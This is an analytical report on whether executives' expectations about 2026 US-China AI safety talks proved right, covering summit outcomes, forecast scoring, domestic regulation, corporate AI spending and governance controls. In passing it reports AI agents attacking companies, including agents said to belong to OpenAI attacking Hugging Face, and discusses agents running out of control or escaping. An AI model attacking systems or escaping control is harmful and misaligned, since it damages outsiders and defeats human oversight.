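Questions about international measures are much rarer. The KPMG and EY-Parthenon results are about the trouble that differing national rules cause companies, and an executive could want those differences removed without wanting governments to agree on limits to AI. Apart from the 88 percent at Yale who wanted Trump to raise AI safety with Xi, the closest evidence comes from the specialists and the public.

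In AXA's 2025 survey, 77 percent of the experts called for global solutions to connected risks. These risks included climate change, cybersecurity and geopolitical instability as well as AI, so the figure does not show how many experts wanted an agreement on AI. In 2026, according to L'ADN, 61 percent of the public preferred decisions about future risks to be made at the continental or global level, but that question also covered much more than AI.

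The Council on Foreign Relations asked specifically about AI, and its experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement. They were comparing possible routes, so an expert could choose this one while thinking that all of them would probably fail. Brandt and Segal call such a deal "a dim prospect" that would leave out most of the world.

AXA's chief executive, Thomas Buberl, said in 2023 that he supported a more global framework for AI and suggested that international efforts on climate change could serve as a model, according to Carrier Management. He acknowledged that governments had found it much harder to align in recent years.

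## Did governments act as the executives expected?

On the day the executives voted in Washington, Forlini published predictions about the coming summit from analysts who follow American and Chinese technology policy. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA expected Trump and Xi to begin discussing AI safety, but thought any agreement was "a long way" off. The two governments had not settled basic questions, such as the state's role or which models to test and how. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the leaders might also discuss a promise not to weaponise AI, and principles to stop non-state actors from using it against financial systems or critical infrastructure.

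The industry asked for much more. Amodei wanted a "speed limit" for AI development, or at least a promise from the United States and China not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. But Trump had just rejected guardrails, and on the same day Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, had called the American debate "fear-mongering".

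The analysts therefore expected talks but no limits. So did most of the executives, if Yale asked them two separate questions about what Trump would do.

### What the two governments announced in September

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI before Xi arrived, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's Commerce Ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

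Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He hoped to start work on protocols for major risks, such as AI agents running out of control. He did not propose a joint slowdown. He said AI laboratories were responsible for their own systems and could slow down whenever they liked.

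Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (*Urgent*, 2026). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced much the same but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

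The White House also said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But Xinhua used "artificial intelligence", as did Guo when he spoke about the talks the following Monday. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Guo described the talks as an "intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The disagreement over the United Nations could matter much more than the one over the name, because Trump later told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI.

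Neither government announced a limit on what anyone may build or release. The channel would let one government warn the other after an AI system had caused trouble, which could help in an emergency but would not prevent it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it very hard for them to take "aggressive action together".

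Triolo was right that the leaders would discuss AI safety. His other prediction was wrong if an agreement to keep talking counts as "any kind of agreement", though he probably meant something more substantial.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 10 November, seven weeks after the summit, Bessent said that the two governments were establishing the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said he also expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, however, the two sides had only agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other about serious incidents, and its scope and operation were unclear.

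Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures.

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In a speech at the summit, he said that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that he would not allow regulation that stifled it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. These positions are consistent if the minimal guardrails are voluntary or very light.

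Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, quotes him saying later in the interview that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

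Requiring a human to take part in every decision would presumably mean that an officer has to approve each strike, whereas requiring one only for the launch of a major operation could let a commander approve a campaign and leave the choice of targets to software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, noted that the American government had not explained which rule it meant. In its own account of the meeting, China referred to keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

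Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but only the American side has described the understanding that way.

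The November dialogue was supposed to turn general promises into procedures. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what, if anything, it produced.

Relations had worsened by then. On 1 December, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, described a new dispute over an American warning to companies operating in China. It also said that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, but did not mention the AI talks. The omission is weak evidence that the talks fell through, since the report was about business conditions.

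### Scoring the forecast

Whether governments acted as the executives expected depends on which account of the Yale poll is correct, Brady's or the one jabarpos.id relayed, and on what "shared limits" means.

| What most executives expected | What would count as action | Result by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump would address AI safety with Xi (Brady) | Discussing the subject | Right |
| Trump would not push for shared limits (jabarpos.id) | Putting AI safety on the agenda | Wrong |
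| Trump would not push for shared limits (jabarpos.id) | Seeking agreed restrictions on AI | Right so far, with some doubt since November |

There is good evidence that Trump put AI safety on the agenda. Bessent said he opened the dialogue at the president's direction, and the White House presented it as an achievement of the summit. If putting safety on the agenda counts as pushing for shared limits, most of the executives were wrong.

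That is a weak reading of "limits", though, because two governments can exchange views for years without restricting anything. If "limits" means restrictions, the September summit went as the executives expected. The published results contain none, and Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything because the United States was leading.

The Shenzhen meeting makes it less certain whether the executives were right. If Bessent described it accurately, Trump accepted a restriction on how armed forces use AI, so an executive who had predicted that he would seek no limits of any kind could be wrong. But the Yale discussion was about the safety of the technology itself, after a swarm of agents had attacked a company, and a rule about military decisions would not have stopped that attack. Trump's minimal guardrails might cover such cases, but he did not say what the guardrails were.

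Whether the executives were right also depends partly on the period the Yale question covered, and no published account gives a deadline. If the question was about the September summit, the executives can already claim to have been right on the strict reading, and the Shenzhen meeting is irrelevant. If it was about Trump's conduct in general, their forecast could still prove wrong at any time before his term ends in January 2029.

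The forecast was about what Trump would push for, not what he would get, so the published results of the talks may never show whether it was right. If Trump had asked Xi to cap the computing power used to train AI models and Xi had refused, the public statements might look the same as they do now. A joint statement could also make Trump look like the advocate of a limit that China had proposed and he had only accepted.

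The most useful evidence would be the American proposals themselves, any draft texts, and the notes each side took in September and November. They would show who proposed what, and whether any American proposal would have barred companies or governments from doing something.

The November AI talks between China and the United States were expected to cover three topics, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It reprints an article from a Chinese social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which had spoken to people close to the negotiations. They hoped the two sides would discuss how to classify AI risks, and would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report one. The third topic was how to bring more countries into the discussion.

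A common scale of risks would give the two governments a shared vocabulary without limiting anyone. A duty to report an escaped model within a fixed time would bind the governments but would not restrict what companies build. A rule that neither country may release a model that fails an agreed safety test would clearly be a shared limit. If the records show that Trump's negotiators asked for such a rule, the executives were wrong on the strict reading too.

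Abiri proposed in a Caixin article that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to real limits if the two governments agreed on requirements and didn't just compare practices.

### Why "three quarters said no" is not a 75 percent chance

About three quarters of the executives expected no push for limits, but that share doesn't measure how likely they thought a push was. If 100 people each saw a 40 percent chance that Trump would press for limits, all 100 would answer "no" when asked whether they expected him to, because each would think it more likely that he wouldn't.

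A split vote is almost as hard to interpret. Suppose that people answer "yes" when they put the chance of action at 50 percent or more and "no" when they put it lower. If 75 out of 100 answer "no", the average chance that the group gives to action could be as low as:

0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 percent,

or almost as high as:

0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 62.5 percent.

Near the top of this range, the group's members on average think that Trump will probably act, even though three quarters of them answered "no". Brady's 74 percent is just as ambiguous in the other direction, because it could come from people who were nearly certain that Trump would discuss AI safety or from people who thought it slightly more likely than not.

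Yale's poll would have recorded the same "no" from an executive who thought an event fairly unlikely and one who thought it almost impossible, so its results don't show how wrong a mistaken answer was. Forecasters often measure this with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Trump did press for limits, an executive who had given it a 40 percent chance would score (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, which is only a mild misjudgement. One who had given it a 5 percent chance would score about 0.90, which is a serious one.

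Even if executives give probabilities, one event is very little evidence of how well they predict politics. A well-informed group might answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, while an uninformed group might get half right. If a group is equally likely to be either, one correct answer raises the chance that it is well informed from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. Eight correct answers out of ten would raise it to about 87 percent.

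If 70 executives make the same prediction, they are all right or all wrong, so their votes are one test of the group rather than 70.

The Yale executives were also clearly wrong at least once, when most of those polled in March 2025 expected Russia and Ukraine to reach a peace agreement within six months. On the same assumptions, one correct prediction and one wrong one would put the chance that the group is well informed at about 39 percent. Even this comparison is rough, because the two audiences were not identical.

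Predicting inaction is also fairly easy. Governments seldom agree to restrict a technology they are competing over, and someone who always answered "no" to such questions would be right most of the time without knowing anything about AI or Trump. To show skill, executives would have to beat that rule by sometimes correctly predicting action when others did not. In September, their relayed forecast matched what the analysts were already telling journalists.

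### Federal rules since 2023

The published Yale questions from September 2026 did not cover what executives expected of American law. But domestic law affects how credible any talk of shared limits with China is, because the US government would need a way to make American companies comply.

Federal rules looked more likely three years earlier. Chief Executive magazine reported that the lawmakers at Yale's online summit in June 2023 agreed that AI needed some regulation, and that Senator Blumenthal said there was "a lot of government support" for it.

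The president, not Congress, took the first major federal action. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they were training the most powerful AI models and to share their safety test results. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold chosen to cover only the largest systems. The order did not require companies to obtain a licence or forbid them to release a model that had done badly in a test.

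Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than 15 months. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without the vote in Congress that repealing a law requires. An executive who heard the lawmakers agree in 2023 and expected lasting federal rules would have been disappointed by early 2025.

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump hosted dozens of technology executives for lunch at the White House. The National reported that the guests included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Trump told reporters afterwards that the executives had signed a "morally binding" agreement, but gave no details. The Associated Press reported that the agreement covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Zuckerberg called these "good steps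 forward" and said they would not be the only ones.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. It may still do some good, because an external auditor could find problems that a company would rather hide, provided that the company gives the auditor access and someone outside the company learns the results. But the accord gives the US government no means of enforcing a limit agreed with China. Trump also said that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee the industry. The executive order he signed that day changed terminology, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in government documents.

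The administration does use binding rules to restrict China, such as the chip controls of November 2026, which came three days before Trump and Xi discussed guardrails. Trump therefore seems to object less to regulation itself than to rules that might slow American companies' AI development.

Congress was busier in September than it had been for some time. Justin Hendrix, editor of the website Tech Policy Press, told a panel at Johns Hopkins University on 11 September that members were "putting out bills rapidly", partly in response to the news (Hendrix 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). Voters seemed to favour action. The National reported that nearly eight in ten told Quinnipiac they preferred safety to winning the AI race. Republicans lost ground in the November midterms, though opinion about AI may have had little to do with it.

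There is only indirect evidence of what happened to the bills. Coverage of the Shenzhen summit mentions no new federal AI safety law, and Trump was still promising there to block heavy regulation. Any bill that Congress has not passed when new members take their seats in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Overriding a Trump veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

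This record fits the doubts about regulators that executives expressed in KPMG's surveys, but it is a poor test of them. KPMG surveyed chief executives around the world, and some other governments did legislate. The executives also doubted that regulators could keep up, whereas the United States has had a president since January 2025 who does not want strict rules. An executive who expected little from Washington because officials wouldn't understand AI may have predicted the outcome correctly but misjudged its cause.

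## Have executives acted on the risks they report?

Executives who worry about AI can act without waiting for governments: they can spend less on it, control how their own companies use it, or call publicly for limits. Most are spending more, and although many have introduced controls, these often fail to keep up with the technology. The best-known public warnings have come from people who build AI.

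### Spending plans

In EY-Parthenon's spring 2026 survey, 80 percent of chief executives planned to raise AI spending that year and 1 percent planned to cut it. EY reported that 48 percent were also buying or selling businesses to get access to technology or AI sooner. In The Conference Board's May survey, where AI remained a top risk, the share of chief executives planning to increase capital spending rose, although capital spending includes buildings and machinery as well as AI.

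Technology companies are the clearest example of spending on AI despite acknowledged risks. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a survey of 500 business leaders in the American technology industry. Ninety-five percent expected their company's AI spending to rise within a year, and 78 percent said adoption was outpacing their company's ability to manage the risks, so at least 73 percent (95 + 78 − 100) said both. Eighty-five percent said their company put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting.

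Even with rising costs, few companies are considering scaling back their use of AI. In EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), almost all senior leaders at companies that pay for AI by the token, a small unit of text, said the cost had made them reconsider their approach. But 37 percent were considering a wider rollout and only 15 percent a narrower one.

The best evidence of restraint is about individual projects. KUNGFU.AI, which sells AI consulting, and Wakefield Research surveyed 300 senior American executives for *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy* (2026). Eighty-eight percent said that concerns about governance, risk or ethics had led their company to delay or stop an AI project that looked profitable. If the answers are accurate, these companies put off or gave up expected profit. However, a company can cancel one project while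 increasing its AI budget, and nearly four in five of the same executives said their company had shortened or overlooked testing to move faster.

### Why a worried executive might still spend

An executive who fears a catastrophe may see no point in holding back alone. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to expand their use of AI. If only one expands, it gains business worth 3 points and its rival loses 3. If both expand, neither gains business from the other. Each expansion also adds to a shared danger, which takes 2 points from each company. The numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

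| | Company B holds back | Company B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −5; B: 1 |
| **Company A expands** | A: 1; B: −5 | A: −4; B: −4 |

Companies A and B face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by expanding, whether or not B does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −4 instead of −5 if B expands. B faces the same choice, so both expand and lose 4 points each, although they would have lost nothing if both had held back.

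The dilemma is worse when there are more companies. If 1,000 companies contribute equally to the danger, a company that holds back removes only a thousandth of it but still loses the business.

A rule that applies to every company changes which choice is better. If a government fines any company 2 points for expanding, A gets −1 by expanding when B holds back and −6 when B expands, so A now does better by holding back in both cases. It would be consistent for an executive who reasons this way to increase her own company's spending and also want Trump to discuss AI safety with Xi.

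Altman used similar reasoning when he asked the government to help with international coordination. Companies that buy AI feel competitive pressure too. "Competitive FOMO [fear of missing out] is real," Tom Puthiyamadam of the accounting firm Grant Thornton said in Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026).

But the table describes OpenAI and Anthropic much better than most of the companies in these surveys. A laboratory that trains a more capable model adds directly to whatever danger such models pose. A toolmaker that buys AI software adds slightly to its supplier's revenue, which may help pay for the next model. Even if many buyers held back together, investors could keep funding the laboratories for some time. The toolmaker's chief executive therefore has little effect on the risk of a catastrophe, whether or not she buys the software.

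The table also assumes that a company loses business by holding back. That is doubtful for many buyers, because 56 percent of the chief executives in PwC's survey said AI had neither increased their revenue nor reduced their costs. Grant Thornton's results were more favourable to AI, with 58 percent of companies that had fully integrated it reporting revenue growth, compared with 15 percent of those still running pilots. But this may be because growing companies have more money to spend on AI.

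The argument shows only that executives can fear AI and still invest in it. Those who think AI is harmless have at least as much reason to invest, so the 80 percent figure is very weak evidence either way about what executives believe.

The argument also does not excuse harm that a company can prevent by itself. If a bank lets AI agents move customers' money without supervision, the bank and its customers bear most of any damage, and the bank can prevent it whatever its rivals do.

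### Controls inside companies

Only 51 percent of the companies in PwC's survey had a formal approach to AI risk, and PwC suggests that not having one may keep the others from investing broadly in AI. PwC presents controls as a way for companies to use more AI, so a company that adopts them isn't necessarily limiting its use of AI.

Companies can have a formal AI policy and still have little control over their AI. On 15 September 2026, the day of the Yale vote, EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives more of the results, from 202 decision-makers at American public companies worth over $1 billion. Almost all the companies had a formal AI policy, but about a quarter could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

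In the same survey, 47 percent said their company had bypassed its own governance process to deploy AI faster. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, applies that share to all the decision-makers, which gives about 95 people. Neely appears to apply it only to those whose companies were testing or using agents, which gives about 86. The difference has little effect on the finding.

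Other surveys show similar gaps. EY (2025) reported that most of the companies it surveyed had scaled up AI, but only a third had all the controls in EY's own framework. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) describes an IBM survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers business and government leaders.

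| Survey | Respondents | Controls reported | Gaps reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, March–April 2025 | 975 senior executives | A third have full controls | 72% have scaled AI in most or all initiatives |
| EY, September 2026 | 202 AI decision-makers | 98% have a formal policy | 26% cannot detect unauthorised agents |
| IBM, October 2026 | More than 3,200 senior executives | 98% assign AI risk at board level | Only 37% have governance designed to scale with agents |
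| EY, December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | 65% can halt an agent immediately | Only 6% can monitor, detect and recover across most or all agents |

Companies have evidently found it easier to write a policy or assign responsibility than to watch what their systems do.

Eight in ten executives in the IBM survey said an AI incident had reached their board or senior management in the past year, but only 40 percent of those organisations cited a change to their AI governance as a response. When deployment outpaced governance, 56 percent said they proceeded within agreed risk limits, while a third said they delayed until the governance was ready. Proceeding within limits may be reasonable for a low-risk system.

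Chief executives seem to be responsible for much of the hurry to adopt AI. People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems* reports on another IBM survey, of 2,000 senior technology executives. Eighty percent said their chief executive was driving their AI programmes, and 77 percent said adoption was already outpacing governance, so at least 57 percent must have said both.

In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers for the consultancy Avanade, 87 percent said their company had to authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive. Of those, 91 percent also wanted more effective controls, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). About 79 percent of all respondents (0.87 × 0.91) therefore wanted both faster approval and better controls. These demands are compatible if the existing checks are slow and also miss problems.

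EY's December survey also supports PwC's view that controls help companies use more AI. Of the few organisations that could monitor, detect and recover from agents' errors, 54 percent trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 percent of the rest. EY warns that this is a correlation. The controls may have made executives more confident, or executives who already wanted to delegate more may have paid for better controls.

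Like PwC, EY sells help with AI controls. Its *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises services for AI accountability, and its *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) makes a commercial case for such measures. Both firms therefore had a reason to look for gaps and publicise them. But respondents reported these gaps in their own organisations, and there is little reason to think they invented most of them.

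Most of these controls address business risk. A bank that logs its agents' actions protects itself against fraud, leaks and lawsuits, but it cannot stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model. Business risk overlaps a little with the wider dangers from AI, since a company that can halt its own agents could also keep them from harming outsiders. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so a customer's controls would not have stopped them.

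### What executives say in public

Many executives stayed silent at the September 2026 meeting because they feared a clash with the Trump administration, according to jabarpos.id, and that fear had some basis. The day before the vote, Trump had boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. The article does not say these measures were punishment for Anthropic's warnings, but an executive whose company depends on federal contracts might still prefer not to find out whether they were.

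Two other accounts describe a similar gap between what executives say privately and publicly, but on different subjects. At the Washington conference in April 2026, Smith heard executives complain privately about self-dealing in Washington and say that Trump was doing long-term damage to the global political system. They didn't want to lose their access to officials, which could be valuable. The head of Hyundai, for example, said that the White House chief of staff had called to apologise after an immigration raid. But Smith found executives optimistic about AI, so his account doesn't suggest that they were hiding a fear of it.

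Sonnenfeld's 2025 account is also about Trump, not AI. He told CNN that 80 percent of the chief executives in his focus group were disappointed with the economy under Trump and that their main concern was the erosion of democracy, according to The Daily Beast's *‘CEO Whisperer’ Reveals Why GOP Execs Are Secretly Slamming Trump*. The CNN reporter Matt Egan said they were silent in public because they "don't want to poke the bear".

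Fear of Trump cannot fully explain why executives have been silent about catastrophe. In June 2023, when Biden was president, none of the chief executives whom Sonnenfeld and Tian quoted from the Yale summit mentioned a danger to humanity. Sonnenfeld and Tian chose the quotations, so they may have left out some warnings. Executives could also have stayed quiet because they knew little about the subject or thought the danger too remote to raise.

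Executives also hide more ordinary doubts about AI. In the survey by KUNGFU.AI and Wakefield Research, 74 percent said they had shown more confidence in their company's AI strategy than they felt. Executives who tell investors that AI will raise profits have an obvious reason not to say that it might be dangerous.

Customers may be another reason for caution. *Americans are growing tired of CEOs lecturing them on social issues* (Wahba, 2026) reports on a Stanford survey of 2,800 Americans. About 55 percent wanted the heads of large companies to take positions on social and political issues, down from 65 percent in 2018. More than 60 percent said they had reduced or stopped spending on products because they disagreed with a company's position, twice the share in 2018. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how much money the companies lost.

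AI is probably a safer subject for chief executives to speak about than most. Wahba reports that Americans mainly want them to comment on issues related to their business, and are especially interested in their views on certain subjects, including AI. Large majorities also support AI safety measures in polls. A chief executive who called for independent safety standards would probably offend fewer customers than one who spoke about guns or abortion, so the administration's reaction may well be the bigger deterrent.

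### Annual reports, open letters and lobbying

Annual reports might seem a better guide to executives' beliefs than an anonymous vote, because they are on the record and companies can be sued over them. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), 12 percent of S&P 500 companies, an index of large American companies, reported AI as a material risk in 2023. The share was 58 percent in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported, and 72 percent in filings up to mid-August 2025. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* puts it at 83 percent as of December 2025. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) also describes a clear rise among large European companies after 2023.

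The increase is large, but it partly reflects lawyers' caution. Companies have to disclose only the risks to which "reasonable investors would attach importance" in their decisions, according to Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*. A company that leaves out a risk may be sued if that risk later hurts its shareholders, while including a warning has almost no downside. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting "inherently defensive", but argues that the risks companies choose to emphasise are still revealing.

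Companies emphasise business risks. In the 2025 filings, 38 percent cited damage to their reputation, for example from a failed project or a chatbot's mistake, and 20 percent cited cybersecurity. Others mentioned regulation, intellectual property and privacy. The closest topic to loss of control in The Conference Board's summary is who is liable when autonomous AI causes harm, one of several legal uncertainties it found in six companies' filings. The summary has no category for catastrophe. That is weak evidence of what executives privately believe, because a warning about human extinction would be of little use to investors.

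Boards have also begun to oversee AI more formally. The share of Fortune 100 companies that disclosed AI as part of the board's oversight rose from 16 to 48 percent in a year, according to an EY study reported by Cybersecurity Dive. But in Grant Thornton's survey of 950 senior business leaders, 75 percent said their boards had approved major AI investments and 48 percent said their boards had set no expectations for governing AI, according to Axios. So at least 23 percent of the leaders reported that their boards had approved such investments without setting any expectations.

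Open letters would be better evidence of concern about catastrophe, since signing one can be politically risky. In July 2026, people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and other firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to get involved in regulating AI, Financial Express reported. The companies behind the White House accord were also technology companies. No comparable letter from the heads of banks, retailers or manufacturers is well known, although less prominent ones may exist. Chris Layden of Kelly spoke on the record after the Yale meeting, but he is one executive and his proposals were mainly about jobs.

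Lobbying records could show whether companies spend money lobbying for the policies their chief executives support in polls. The published survey results don't include this comparison, so it is unclear whether companies outside the AI industry have lobbied for limits on frontier models, against them or not at all. American lobbyists must report their clients, the issues they worked on and their income or spending, but not which side they took, so a company that lists an AI bill may want Congress to strengthen it or block it. Many companies also leave such work to trade associations.

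Researchers can't yet test whether worried executives behave differently from the rest, even with complete lobbying records. The polls were anonymous, so outside researchers can't match an executive's answer to her company's budget, controls or lobbying.

Yale's 2023 poll reported executives' views on AI risk and AI investment separately. It found that 42 percent said AI could destroy humanity within ten years and 71 percent said their business was underinvesting in AI. If the same people answered both questions, between 31 percent (13 out of 42) and 100 percent of the worried group thought their business was spending too little. Among the 58 percent who were "not worried", the share was between 50 percent (29 out of 58) and 100 percent. The worried executives could therefore have been much less eager to spend than the others, or much more so. If Yale kept the individual votes, it could publish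 the combined answers without naming anyone.
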